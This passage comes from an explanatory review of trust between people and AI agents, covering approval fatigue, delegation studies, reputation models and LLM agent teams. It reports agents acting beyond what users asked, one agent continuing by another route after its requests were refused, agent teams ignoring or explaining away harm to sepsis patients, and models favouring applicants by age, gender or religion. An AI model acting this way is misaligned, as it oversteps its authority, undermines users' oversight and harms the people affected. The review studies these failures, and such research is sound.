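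Programmers may also be a poor guide to how other people should supervise agents, because programmers can test code and usually undo a change. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and the plumbing firm's agent mostly emails customers.

### How carefully people review requests

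In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred deserved a refusal. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they exercise judgment when the agent asks about its general approach.

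A better test is how people respond to requests they ought to refuse. In the company's own test, 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The share fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after they had seen more than 50 requests. This decline looks more like fatigue or habit than well-founded trust, because a long run of harmless requests doesn't make a dangerous command any safer, even if it gives people reason to expect the next request to be harmless.

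People working on their own projects have more to lose than paid testers and might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the post promotes a feature that replaces most human approval with automated checks. But Simon Willison, an independent developer, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe.

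Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, appointments and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven that went too far. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

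The first group let through 40% of the overreaching actions, the second 46% and the third 60%. Setting rules didn't help much because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. The comparison isn't entirely fair because Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. The difference between the second and third groups was also not statistically reliable.

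Approving such an action isn't always a mistake, because a person who is glad of the extra help can extend the agent's authority. In the first group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. So people distinguished between actions, though 35% also let it read private messages unrelated to the task. They might have been more careful with their own messages.

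### What people want to delegate

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person judged nine of 45 imaginary tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

People were most willing to delegate travel (2.40 on average) and communication (2.37), and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support (1.51). They wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. Willingness to delegate was closely linked to trust, rising 0.47 points for each extra point of trust in the agent on a five-point scale. People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they feared their life would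 become less fulfilling. Worries about privacy made no detectable difference after controlling for the other factors.

Many people wanted the agent to do most of the work and leave the decision to them. One person would let it find appointment times but wanted to approve the booking. Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and describe it as a common preference. However, people explicitly kept a right to review, approve or decide in only 9% of the written answers. The other respondents may have taken that right for granted, or they may not have thought about it until an agent acted without asking.

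### Bad output and exceeded authority

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied what happens when it does. Twenty computer science students each used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each of five tasks, they rated the agent from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
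| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out because all 20 students objected that the agent had sent it without asking. The assignment had higher stakes, but the agent only named a file, which the student could check before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people demand approval. They suspect it matters more whether an action is irreversible and visible to others, but the email differed from the other tasks in too many ways to be sure.

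They use the term *delegation regret* for what the students felt when the agent had done the job competently but they wished it had asked first. This differs from regret over bad output. Suppose the manager's agent answers a complaint and gives the wrong date for the next visit. She regrets the output, and a more accurate agent would have avoided the mistake. Suppose instead that it sends a polite, correct reply that includes a 10% refund, which the owner would have agreed to. The result is fine, but nobody had authorised the agent to give away money, and a more accurate agent might do the same. She needs a rule about refunds, or an agent that asks for approval before offering one. In Mayer's terms, the wrong date is a failure of ability and the refund is closer to a failure of integrity.

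The email task doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of regret. Students also gave it the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may have been disappointment with the result. And the agent had arguably stayed within its authority, since the task was to send an email. One student admitted telling it to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a review. People who say "email the professor" may mean "write it, show me, then send it". The schedule is a clearer case, because it was useful but eight students were still surprised that the agent had saved a file nobody had asked for.

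The students were new to agents of this kind, and they all did the tasks in the same order. But experienced practitioners told Salerno and colleagues similar stories. One gave an agent access to an entire workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. The agent had permission to change them, but the user hadn't asked it to. Another practitioner refused several of an agent's requests while using it to fix a bug. The agent then stopped asking and continued a different way, and the user couldn't tell whether it had found a legitimate alternative or bypassed the refusals.

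### Delegating work one can't judge

Approval is worth little if the person doesn't understand what she is approving. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists at a large technology company think aloud while working with a coding agent. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task the company had used to assess applicants for a data-science job.

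The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions included this fact. Participants therefore had to invent a substitute, and the agent tended to do this badly. For example, it might label people who work long hours as likely to leave, and then use their hours to predict the label. Such a model can be over 90% accurate without helping to predict who will really leave. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this kind of flaw, and none of them noticed.

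People who kept more control over the work understood the result better (a correlation of 0.73) but completed less of the task (−0.59). One designer sent the agent only two prompts and submitted complete work, but didn't realise that the data lacked the crucial information and couldn't explain how the model worked. The time limit made some of this trade-off inevitable. Expertise helped, but three of the eight participants with the most data-science expertise scored zero for understanding after leaving most of the work to the agent.

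Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI and were comfortable delegating to it were more confident in their finished work (0.68), but graders did not rate that work more highly. With only 20 people, the study could have missed a modest link between trust and quality. Still, confidence was a poor guide to whether delegation had gone well, as it was for Herdagdelen and colleagues' analysts.

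People also misjudged how closely they supervised the agent. Before the task, they placed themselves on a five-point scale from leaving everything to the agent to doing everything themselves, and two researchers later rated what they had done. Seven of the 12 less expert participants were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. Their answers referred to their usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain part of the gap. Even so, if the owner of the plumbing firm wants to know how closely the manager supervises the email agent, a log of which replies she opened would be better evidence than her own estimate.

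## How does trust pass between people and agents in a network?

The manager at the plumbing firm can judge her email agent by using it, watching it and asking for its reasons. These methods don't help if the agent has to order a boiler from a wholesaler that nobody at the firm has dealt with and that answers through its own sales agent. The firm then has to rely on what others know about the wholesaler and decide how far to trust them.

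### Trusting a stranger

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, designed a model called FIRE for agents in this position. They had in mind open systems, where agents with different owners come and go and no central authority controls them. FIRE uses four kinds of evidence:

- Interaction trust comes from the agent's own past dealings with the other party.
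- Role-based trust comes from rules about who the other party is, such as "authorised dealers deliver what they promise". The agent's owner supplies the rules.
- Witness reputation comes from others who have dealt with the party. The agent asks its acquaintances, who either give their ratings or name someone else who may know.
- Certified reputation comes from references that the party has collected from past customers and shows on request, much as a job applicant does. Digital signatures reveal whether anyone has altered them.

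Ratings run from −1 to +1, and recent ones count for more. For each kind of evidence, FIRE calculates a trust value *T*, which is normally a weighted average of the ratings, and a reliability ρ between 0 and 1. The reliability is higher when there are more recent ratings and when they agree. With the settings that Huynh and colleagues used, one fresh rating gives a reliability of 0.5, two identical ones give 0.75 and three give 0.875. The overall trust value is then

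trust = sum of (*W* × ρ × *T*) / sum of (*W* × ρ)

where *W* is the importance that the user attaches to each kind of evidence. Huynh and colleagues set it at 2 for the agent's own experience, 2 for rules, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references.

The plumbing firm has no experience of the wholesaler and no rule that applies to it. If witnesses give it 0.2 with a reliability of 0.6, and its references give it 0.9 with a reliability of 0.8, then

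trust = (1 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.48

The references have a low *W* because the wholesaler chose which ones to show. FIRE also calculates how reliable the overall value is. Here the reliability is only 0.18 out of 1 because the two most important kinds of evidence are missing.

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulation with 100 service providers, about half of them bad or erratic. Each purchase was worth between −10 and 10 points to the customer. One group of 500 customers used FIRE to choose providers, and another used SPORAS, a central service that collects every customer's ratings. By the fifth purchase, the FIRE group averaged 5.1 points and the SPORAS group 3.5.

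FIRE did better than SPORAS while using far fewer ratings, about three per evaluation after ten rounds compared with about sixteen. But the simulated service got worse with distance, so a provider that served one customer well could serve another badly. SPORAS treated all ratings alike, while FIRE gave more weight to the customer's own experience. If every customer had received the same service, FIRE's advantage would probably have been smaller.

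References were especially useful to newcomers. Customers who could see them were gaining 5.9 points by their eighth purchase, whereas customers who had only their own experience and witnesses had reached 2.6 by their tenth. However, every agent in the simulation told the truth, so nobody could forge a good reference, although providers could leave out bad ones.

### Discounting a report

This version of FIRE gives a stranger's report as much weight as one from a witness with a long record of accuracy. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang set out in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, can discount each report by how far the listener trusts the reporter. It represents an opinion as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. As Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, explain, someone who has seen *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones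 has the opinion

- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

After seven good outcomes and one bad one, the opinion is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). It uses the same counts as the beta estimate but also records how much evidence it is based on. The beta estimate is 0.5 after one good and one bad outcome, and also after a hundred of each, but the uncertainty is 0.5 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

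Now let A be the plumbing firm, X the wholesaler and B a friend at another firm who has bought from X. A's opinion of B as a source of information is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and B's opinion of X is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). A multiplies B's belief and disbelief by its own belief in B, and everything else becomes uncertainty:

- belief = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- disbelief = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- uncertainty = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36

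A's opinion of X is therefore (0.56, 0.08, 0.36). By the formulas above, A would have the same uncertainty after about 3.6 outcomes of its own, so the friend's eight outcomes count for less than half as much as eight of A's own.

A's distrust of B makes A less certain about X but doesn't count against X. If A were sure that B's reports were worthless, A's opinion about X would be (0, 0, 1), as though B had said nothing. This is sensible when an unreliable reporter is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, but it wastes information when the reporter is always wrong, like the worst advisor in Jones and colleagues' experiments. A could then believe the opposite of each report.

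When A weighs B's report about someone else, A's opinion of B also has to be about how well B judges others, since B may be an excellent plumber but a poor judge of wholesalers. *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback* (Klos and La Poutré, 2004) leaves discounting out of its model for this reason, arguing that an agent's reputation for doing a task well is different from its reputation for providing reliable information about others.

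### Why long chains carry little information

An opinion can also pass through several people. The table shows how B's original opinion of X changes along the chain if every listener has the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) of the person they heard it from.

| Reporters between A and X | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Equivalent number of direct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8 |
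| 1 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.7 |

With five reporters in the chain, eight outcomes count for less than one that A has seen for itself, even though everyone in the chain is fairly trustworthy. Huynh and colleagues limit their agents' search for witnesses to five referrals, partly because distant witnesses are less reliable and less relevant.

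How much information is lost at each step depends on the discounting rule. Encyclopedia.pub's *Evidence-based Subjective Logic* describes a variant that discounts the evidence behind an opinion instead of the opinion itself. If A gave B's evidence a weight of 0.8, the eight outcomes would count as 6.4, and A's uncertainty would be 0.24 instead of 0.36. A network's designer has to choose between such rules, and a rule that makes sense in theory may discount too much or too little for the reporters in that network.

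### Reports with a common origin

Several independent reports are better than one. Suppose three friends have each had seven good deliveries and one bad one from the wholesaler, and the firm trusts all three completely. It can add their counts to get 21 good deliveries and 3 bad ones, which lowers its uncertainty from 0.20 with one friend's report to 0.08 with all three.

But the three friends may never have bought anything from the wholesaler, and may all be repeating the same trade magazine's test of eight deliveries. The firm then has only eight outcomes to go on, however many people mention them. Jøsang and colleagues give the example of someone whose friends all predict sunshine because they have seen the same weather forecast, so asking one friend would have been enough. For opinions like these, the researchers' method averages the counts instead of adding them, so the firm's uncertainty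 stays at 0.20.

Reports can also partly overlap. If two friends have each seen eight deliveries, and four of those are deliveries they both saw, the firm has evidence from twelve. It needs to know how much the reports overlap to work this out, but Jøsang and colleagues acknowledge that dependent opinions are hard to identify.

The problem is likely to be common among agents. Three agents that run on the same language model may recommend the same wholesaler because of something they all learned in training, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. An opinion can also come back to its source. If the firm praises the wholesaler to a friend, who tells a supplier, whose agent then recommends the wholesaler to the firm, the firm may mistake its own opinion for new evidence.

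### Trust within a team

People who work with the same robots also tell each other how the robots are doing. Guo, Yang and Shi's *TIP* (trust inference and propagation) is an attempt to model this. Most earlier models covered one person and one robot, and *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) still found very little research on larger teams.

When a person works with a robot herself, the model updates her trust with weighted counts of successes and failures, as in Guo and Yang's earlier work. When a teammate tells her his own rating of the robot, it calculates

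change = weight × her trust in the teammate × (his rating − her rating)

If a teammate rates a drone higher than a person does, the difference is multiplied by her trust in him and by a weight, then added to her count of successes. If he rates it lower, the size of the difference adds to her count of failures instead, with a separate weight. For example, a person with 6 successes and 4 failures has a trust in the drone of 6 / 10, or 0.6. A teammate whom she trusts at 0.8 rates the drone at 0.9. If her weight for successes is 5, her count of successes rises by 5 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 1.2, and her trust becomes 7.2 / 11.2, or 0.64.

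This model differs from subjective logic in two ways. First, a teammate who agrees with her has no effect, whereas in subjective logic an independent report that agreed would make her more certain. Second, if he repeats his rating of 0.9 in the next session without having seen the drone do anything new, her trust rises again. People may well react like this, but it would be a poor rule for an agent because it counts the same evidence twice.

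Guo, Yang and Shi tested the model with 15 pairs of people who used two drones to look for threats in images. One drone was 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, every participant worked with one drone, chosen at random, and then saw how many times it had been right. Participants rated their drone and shared the rating with their partner. Then they rated their partner's drone and their partner. Bonuses depended on the team's performance, so nobody had a reason to mislead their partner.

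On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for a version that ignored partners' ratings. However, that version is the same model with the weights for partners' ratings set to zero, so the full model was almost bound to fit better. The researchers also measured the errors on the ratings they had used to fit both versions. Predicting sessions that the model had not seen would have been a stricter test. Participants had to rate the partner's drone right after hearing the partner's opinion of it, which probably made that opinion more influential than it would be in a normal working day.

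### When one component fails

One agent's failure can lower trust in another even if nobody passes on a report. Kox found this when participants moved from one partner to the next, and Kim and colleagues found it when students rated an advisor and an AI as a team. Neither result shows how people treat a working component beside a faulty one in the same system, because Kox's partners worked one after the other and the students' joint rating didn't separate the advisor from the AI.

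Some of this spillover is reasonable. Suppose a customer of the plumbing firm gets the wrong date for a visit. The scheduling agent supplies a wrong date in 1% of cases, and the email agent miscopies a correct one in 3%. There is about a 75% chance that the email agent is to blame, but until someone reads the log, the manager has reason to trust both agents a little less. If the log shows that the scheduling agent got the date wrong, she can stop blaming the email agent. She may still worry about the email agent if both run on the same model, since they could share a weakness with dates.

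### Sharing out the blame

Often an agent has no log to check and learns only how well the whole job went. Klos and La Poutré studied this with 50 simulated agents in a ring. Each agent had a fact next to it, with the value 0 or 1. In the main experiments, each agent had to report three facts, its own and those of its two neighbours. It could ask other agents, who were honest but sometimes wrong. Afterwards it learned what share of its three answers was correct, but not which ones.

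The agent uses this share of right answers to update its trust in everyone who gave it information. If two of the three answers were right, each informant whose value it used gets two-thirds of a success and one-third of a failure, and each informant who gave the opposite value gets the reverse. In that round, the informant responsible for the wrong answer therefore gets as much credit as those responsible for the right ones, and anyone who contradicted the wrong answer is penalized.

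Over many rounds, the agent still comes to trust better informants more. Suppose it always uses one informant's value for one of three facts and gets the other two right 80% of the time. If that informant is always right, the average score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.87. If the informant is always wrong, it is (0 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.53. The agent's trust therefore settles near 0.87 or 0.53, when it should be near 1 or 0. An informant who is never right seems to be right slightly more than half the time. The difference between the two scores is one divided by the number of facts, so with ten facts it would be only 0.1, and the agent would need far more rounds to detect it.

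In the simulations, agents that could see only their own fact got about 67% of their answers right, as expected from knowing one fact and guessing two. Agents that could also ask their two neighbours reached about 95%. Adding more connections lowered their accuracy, because conflicting reports made it harder to work out who had contributed what. Performance fell sharply when agents passed on opinions they had revised after hearing from others. An informant's reports then kept changing, so its past accuracy was a poor guide to its next report.

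The manager would face the same problem if she judged ten agents by the firm's monthly customer ratings. She would learn more by rerunning failed jobs with one agent's message corrected.

### False reports, collusion and new identities

All of these models assume that reporters are honest, but a wholesaler that profits from a good reputation has reason to fake one. Suppose five real customers rate it at −0.6, and the wholesaler invents fifteen more who rate it at +1. In a simple average, its rating rises from −0.6 to +0.6.

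Subjective logic offers some protection against false reports from strangers. If a firm has no evidence about a reporter, its opinion of that reporter is (0, 0, 1), meaning no belief, no disbelief and full uncertainty. Reports from such reporters add nothing, however many there are. But the firm also ignores honest strangers, so a new firm that knows nobody can't learn from anyone.

Another defence is to check witnesses' reports against experience. TRAVOS, one of the systems that Huynh and colleagues review, compares what a witness said about a party with how that party then performed, and weights the witness's later reports accordingly. This works against careless liars, but a patient one could report truthfully on small orders for months and then lie about a big one.

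Huynh and colleagues also describe a scheme by Jurca and Faltings that pays for reports in a way that makes agents who report falsely gradually lose money. It handles only reports of whether a party cooperated or cheated, so it may not work for finer ratings of quality.

A party can collude with its referees to produce inflated references. Digital signatures don't prevent this, because a signature proves who wrote a reference and that nobody has changed it, but an accomplice can still sign a false one. References can also mislead without collusion, because the party knows who wrote each one. For example, a customer who depends on a wholesaler may avoid giving it a bad reference in case it retaliates.

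A person or agent can also use a good reputation to cheat others. When Huynh and colleagues were writing, the auction site eBay added up ratings of −1, 0 and +1 from the previous six months. A seller with 100 good ratings who then cheated five buyers would still have scored 95, well above an honest newcomer. Giving recent ratings more weight, as FIRE does, reveals such a change sooner, although the first few buyers still lose their money.

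Finally, a party with a bad reputation can leave and return under a new name. The reputation system SPORAS removes the incentive to do this by starting newcomers at the lowest possible score. But an honest newcomer then has the same score as the worst cheat, and may give up before earning a better one. This dilemma is probably worse for software agents than for people, since an owner can create a thousand agents in an afternoon.

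Protocols for communication between different companies' agents deal mostly with identity. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, published in 2025, an agent presents a card that lists its skills and explains how to connect to it. The agent's owner writes the card. Even if a plumbing firm can verify who issued a wholesaler's card, it still needs ratings from others, or a small trial order, to find out whether the wholesaler's agent performs as described.

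### Checking less in a team

Honest agents that work together can still fail if each leaves the checking to the others. A single agent that tests its work 90% of the time lets 10% through untested. If nine agents share the work and each independently tests the result 10% of the time, nobody tests it in 39% of cases (0.9⁹ = 0.39). Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

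*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of language-model agents. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. In some runs, a single agent did all the work. In others, a project-manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. All the agents in a team ran on the same model.

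With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points), and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or a team on a different task, therefore poorly predicts how safely a team will work.

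The researchers then had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Some agents in teams saw the harm and ignored it, explained it away or left it for another agent to fix. Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams did. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points, so these behaviours could account for 84% of the gap.

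That figure is uncertain because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the work to single agents or teams at random but didn't control which runs included testing. Something else may have caused both the lack of testing and the poor results. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant.

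The way the project manager divided the work probably mattered too. A single agent has to put the whole program together, so testing it is part of the job. In the teams, each coder was responsible for one part and nobody was responsible for the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assignment can be sensible, since an agent that changes things outside it can also do harm. They measured only what the agents did, not how much the agents trusted one another.

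Many obvious remedies didn't reliably help, including having agents review each other's work, telling reviewers to look for safety problems, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task, but only with two of the models. Teams did best when the project manager both wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with ordinary teams, and these teams did at least as well as single agents. On the news task, they came close to single agents with every model except Opus 4.6.

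A third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals for sometimes unethical clients, gave similar results with Opus 4.1. Teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead made their proposals more ethical than the single agent's. The gaps were mostly smaller with the other models. All five models were Anthropic's, and agents built on other companies' models may divide responsibility differently.

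At the plumbing firm, the email agent may send a customer a date because it came from the scheduling agent, and the manager may not check the date because the email agent has already handled it. The owner could instead make the email agent responsible for every date a customer receives, and let it check the plumbers' calendars and correct the schedule.

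## How well do AI agents judge whom to rely on?

Artificial trust is an AI agent's estimate of how far it can rely on someone. A plumbing firm's email agent needs this estimate when a plumber writes that he will finish a job by 3:00 and the agent has to decide whether to promise the next customer a visit at 3:30. It can make the promise if the finishing times he gives are usually right, but otherwise it should leave a longer gap or ask the manager.

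An agent may also need to know how far people trust it. *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that a person drives, following an agent's instructions, until the agent detects danger and takes over. Suppose the driver can brake in time in 95% of emergencies if she tries, but trusts the agent so little that she obeys only 60% of its warnings. The agent should expect her to brake in time in 57% of cases (0.95 × 0.6). If it considered only her skill, it would often take over too late.

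An agent that estimates its own reliability well could also notice when someone trusts it too little and start giving reasons for its instructions. But Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could instead change only how people perceive it. The methods that correct a person's underestimate can also win undeserved trust.

### Estimating ability and willingness

Most models of artificial trust ask whether a person can do a task and whether she will. Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, programmed a robot to estimate both during a simulated rescue mission. A player and the robot had ten minutes to search ten areas, clear obstacles and bring six victims to safety. For each kind of task, the robot calculated

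trust = can + will

Both estimates started at 0, and the robot kept the total between −1 and 1. Each of the player's actions raised or lowered the estimates by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on its importance. If she reported a critically injured victim who wasn't there, both fell by 0.4. The robot also adjusted its estimate of willingness to account for people's tendency to prefer easier tasks, and became more confident in an estimate when successive observations agreed.

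The robot added its estimates of a player's ability and willingness, so a player with 0.5 for ability and −0.5 for willingness got a total of 0, the same as a player it knew nothing about. But success requires both. If a player attempts only 20% of her tasks and completes 90% of those, the robot should expect her to complete 18% of all her tasks. The robot also treated a false report of a victim as a lie, although the player might have pressed the wrong button.

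Such estimates are hard to verify. In *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024) argue that a person's trustworthiness has no ground truth, so researchers should judge a model by whether it improves the team's performance and people's satisfaction. This seems too pessimistic for narrow tasks, since someone could compare the email agent's estimates of plumbers' punctuality with when the plumbers actually finished. Willingness is harder to check, because a plumber who turns down a job may be unwilling or just busy.

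### Telling people how far the agent trusts them

In the rescue experiment, 120 people each played one of six versions of the game. For five of the versions, computer science students each designed a different way for the robot to communicate its trust, as part of their bachelor's projects. The robot wrote chat messages, displayed charts or paused the game to show summaries. In the sixth version, it never mentioned its trust.

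Players trusted the robot more in the four versions where it gave reasons for its estimates. Average trust in those versions ranged from 4.09 to 4.24 out of 5, compared with 3.66 when the robot said nothing about trust. Trust in a version with a bar chart but no reasons didn't differ significantly from either, so the experiment doesn't establish that the reasons caused the increase. Because each student had built a different version, the experiment also can't separate the effects of charts, text and timing.

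In three of the five versions, the robot's final estimate of players' competence was higher, about 0.8 instead of 0.66. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that some players may have used the robot's comments as a guide to how they should act. If so, the higher estimates may partly reflect players learning to score well with the robot.

The robot's trust was high in all six versions, so the messages players received were mostly positive. *Communicating Trust Beliefs and Decisions in Human-AI Teams*, a bachelor's thesis (Sahin, 2024), reports that chat messages that gave reasons raised trust from 3.49 to 4.09. This is one of the conditions in the larger experiment, so it doesn't independently confirm that experiment's result.

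*The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork* (Guan, 2024), a master's thesis, found no significant benefit from messages about a robot's trust in people. Forty people played a similar game with a robot whose trust in them ranged from 0 to 1. The robot's trust fell by 0.1 when they answered a request slowly, for example, and the robot stopped asking for help when its trust was below 0.3. The robot acted on its trust in both groups, but only one group received messages that mentioned it. That group's average trust in the robot was 5.63 out of 7, compared with 5.40 in the other group. The study could reliably detect only a very large effect.

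Nine people who received the messages about trust said the robot didn't trust them enough, compared with two in the other group. In the middle of the game, the robot also trusted the group that received the messages less (0.50 against 0.59). Guan suggests that people may become less willing to help a robot that says it distrusts them. The longer messages may also have slowed people's answers, and slow answers lowered the robot's trust.

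In a trial run, the robot's trust started at 0.5 and fell quickly because new players missed some of its requests. The robot then made fewer requests, so players had little chance to regain its trust. Guan raised the starting value to 0.7. The email agent could get stuck in the same way if it stopped booking a plumber for urgent jobs after one late arrival.

An agent can also act on its estimate of someone's willingness without announcing it. In her dissertation, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) had 72 people carry out rescue missions with two robots. One robot divided the work according to which tasks the person had said they were willing to do, and the other used a fixed plan. To make some tasks unpopular, the game slowed players down in water and played a repeated beep. Among the 64 people who were more willing to do some tasks than others,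 56% preferred the robot that considered their wishes and 25% preferred the other. They didn't trust the first robot significantly more than the second. Many also said their wishes should count for less when a task was important or urgent.

### Language models' judgments of people

Unlike the rescue robots, which followed their designers' scoring rules, a language model can judge a person from a description without any explicit rule. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared five models with human participants on five decisions: how to rate a senior manager, how much to lend a business owner, how much to donate to someone founding a charity, how many days to travel with a guide, and how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The 43,200 simulations varied the person's competence, benevolence and integrity, as well as age, gender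 and religion.

Both the models and the people generally responded to competence and integrity in the expected direction, but the models reacted more strongly. The models' average rating of the manager was 3.58 points higher when the description indicated high rather than low competence, compared with a difference of 1.57 points for people. People also tended to assume that a competent person was kind and honest, while the models kept the three qualities more separate, which is closer to Mayer's model. But the descriptions made these qualities obvious, whereas the email agent would have to infer them from a plumber's messages and record.

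The study had no correct loan or donation to compare the models' choices with, so it can't show whether they trusted people too much or too little. The effects of demographic details are more clearly a problem. Some models consistently favoured older and male loan applicants or changed their donations according to religion, while the human participants' biases were weaker and less consistent. The models also differed from one another, and some were nearly neutral, so a firm that switched models could unknowingly change which people its agent favoured.

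Xie and colleagues (2024), cited in Chu and Huang's *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), found that models playing the trust game were biased towards some kinds of partner. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that models, like people, trusted the same text more when it was labelled as human-written. Chen (2026) studied how models' trust forms, collapses and recovers when checking a partner uses resources.

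### Calculating how far to rely

Researchers can tell whether a model relies on a partner too much or too little only if they know the right amount. In October 2026, Chu and Huang published a benchmark that makes this possible. Its 324 scenarios cover 23 kinds of collaboration, such as choosing between advisers, delegating work and sharing information. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions in a row. The instructions give the partner's chance of success under different conditions, the penalty for each action and failure, and what the model will learn from each action.

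Since the rules are known, Chu and Huang can calculate the best decision by backward induction. They start with the last decision, find the cheapest action in every situation that could arise, and then use those costs to work out the earlier decisions. The cost-to-go of an action is the expected cost of taking it now and making the best possible decisions afterwards:

*Q*ₜ(*h*, *a*) = E[*c*ₜ | *h*, *a*] + Σₒ P(*o* | *h*, *a*) × *V*ₜ₊₁(*h*, *a*, *o*)

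*V*ₜ(*h*) = the lowest *Q*ₜ(*h*, *a*) of any available action

Here *h* is all the information available to the model so far, *a* is the action and *c*ₜ is its cost at step *t*. The sum covers each piece of feedback *o* that the action might produce, weighting the lowest later cost *V* by the probability of that feedback. No costs remain after the third decision, so *V*₄ = 0.

In one scenario, an agent must complete three jobs: first a small one of type X, then one of type Y, then a large one of type X. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup, which always succeeds but reveals nothing about the partner. There is a 70% chance that the partner is good at X. A good partner succeeds at X 90% of the time and a bad one 30%, so the overall chance of success is 72%. On the first job, failure costs 4 and the backup costs 1.8. On the last, failure costs 12 and the backup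 costs 3.5. After the first job, a software update may change how good the partner is at X.

If the partner succeeds at the first job, its updated chance of failing the last one is 26.5%. Delegating the last job then costs 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 on average, which is less than the 3.5 for the backup. If the partner fails the first job, delegating the last one costs 5.88 on average, so the agent should pay for the backup.

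Now the agent can compare its options for the first job. The Y job adds 2.24 in both cases:

- Delegate: 4 × 0.28 + 2.24 + (0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 3.5) = 6.63
- Backup: 1.8 + 2.24 + 3.5 = 7.54

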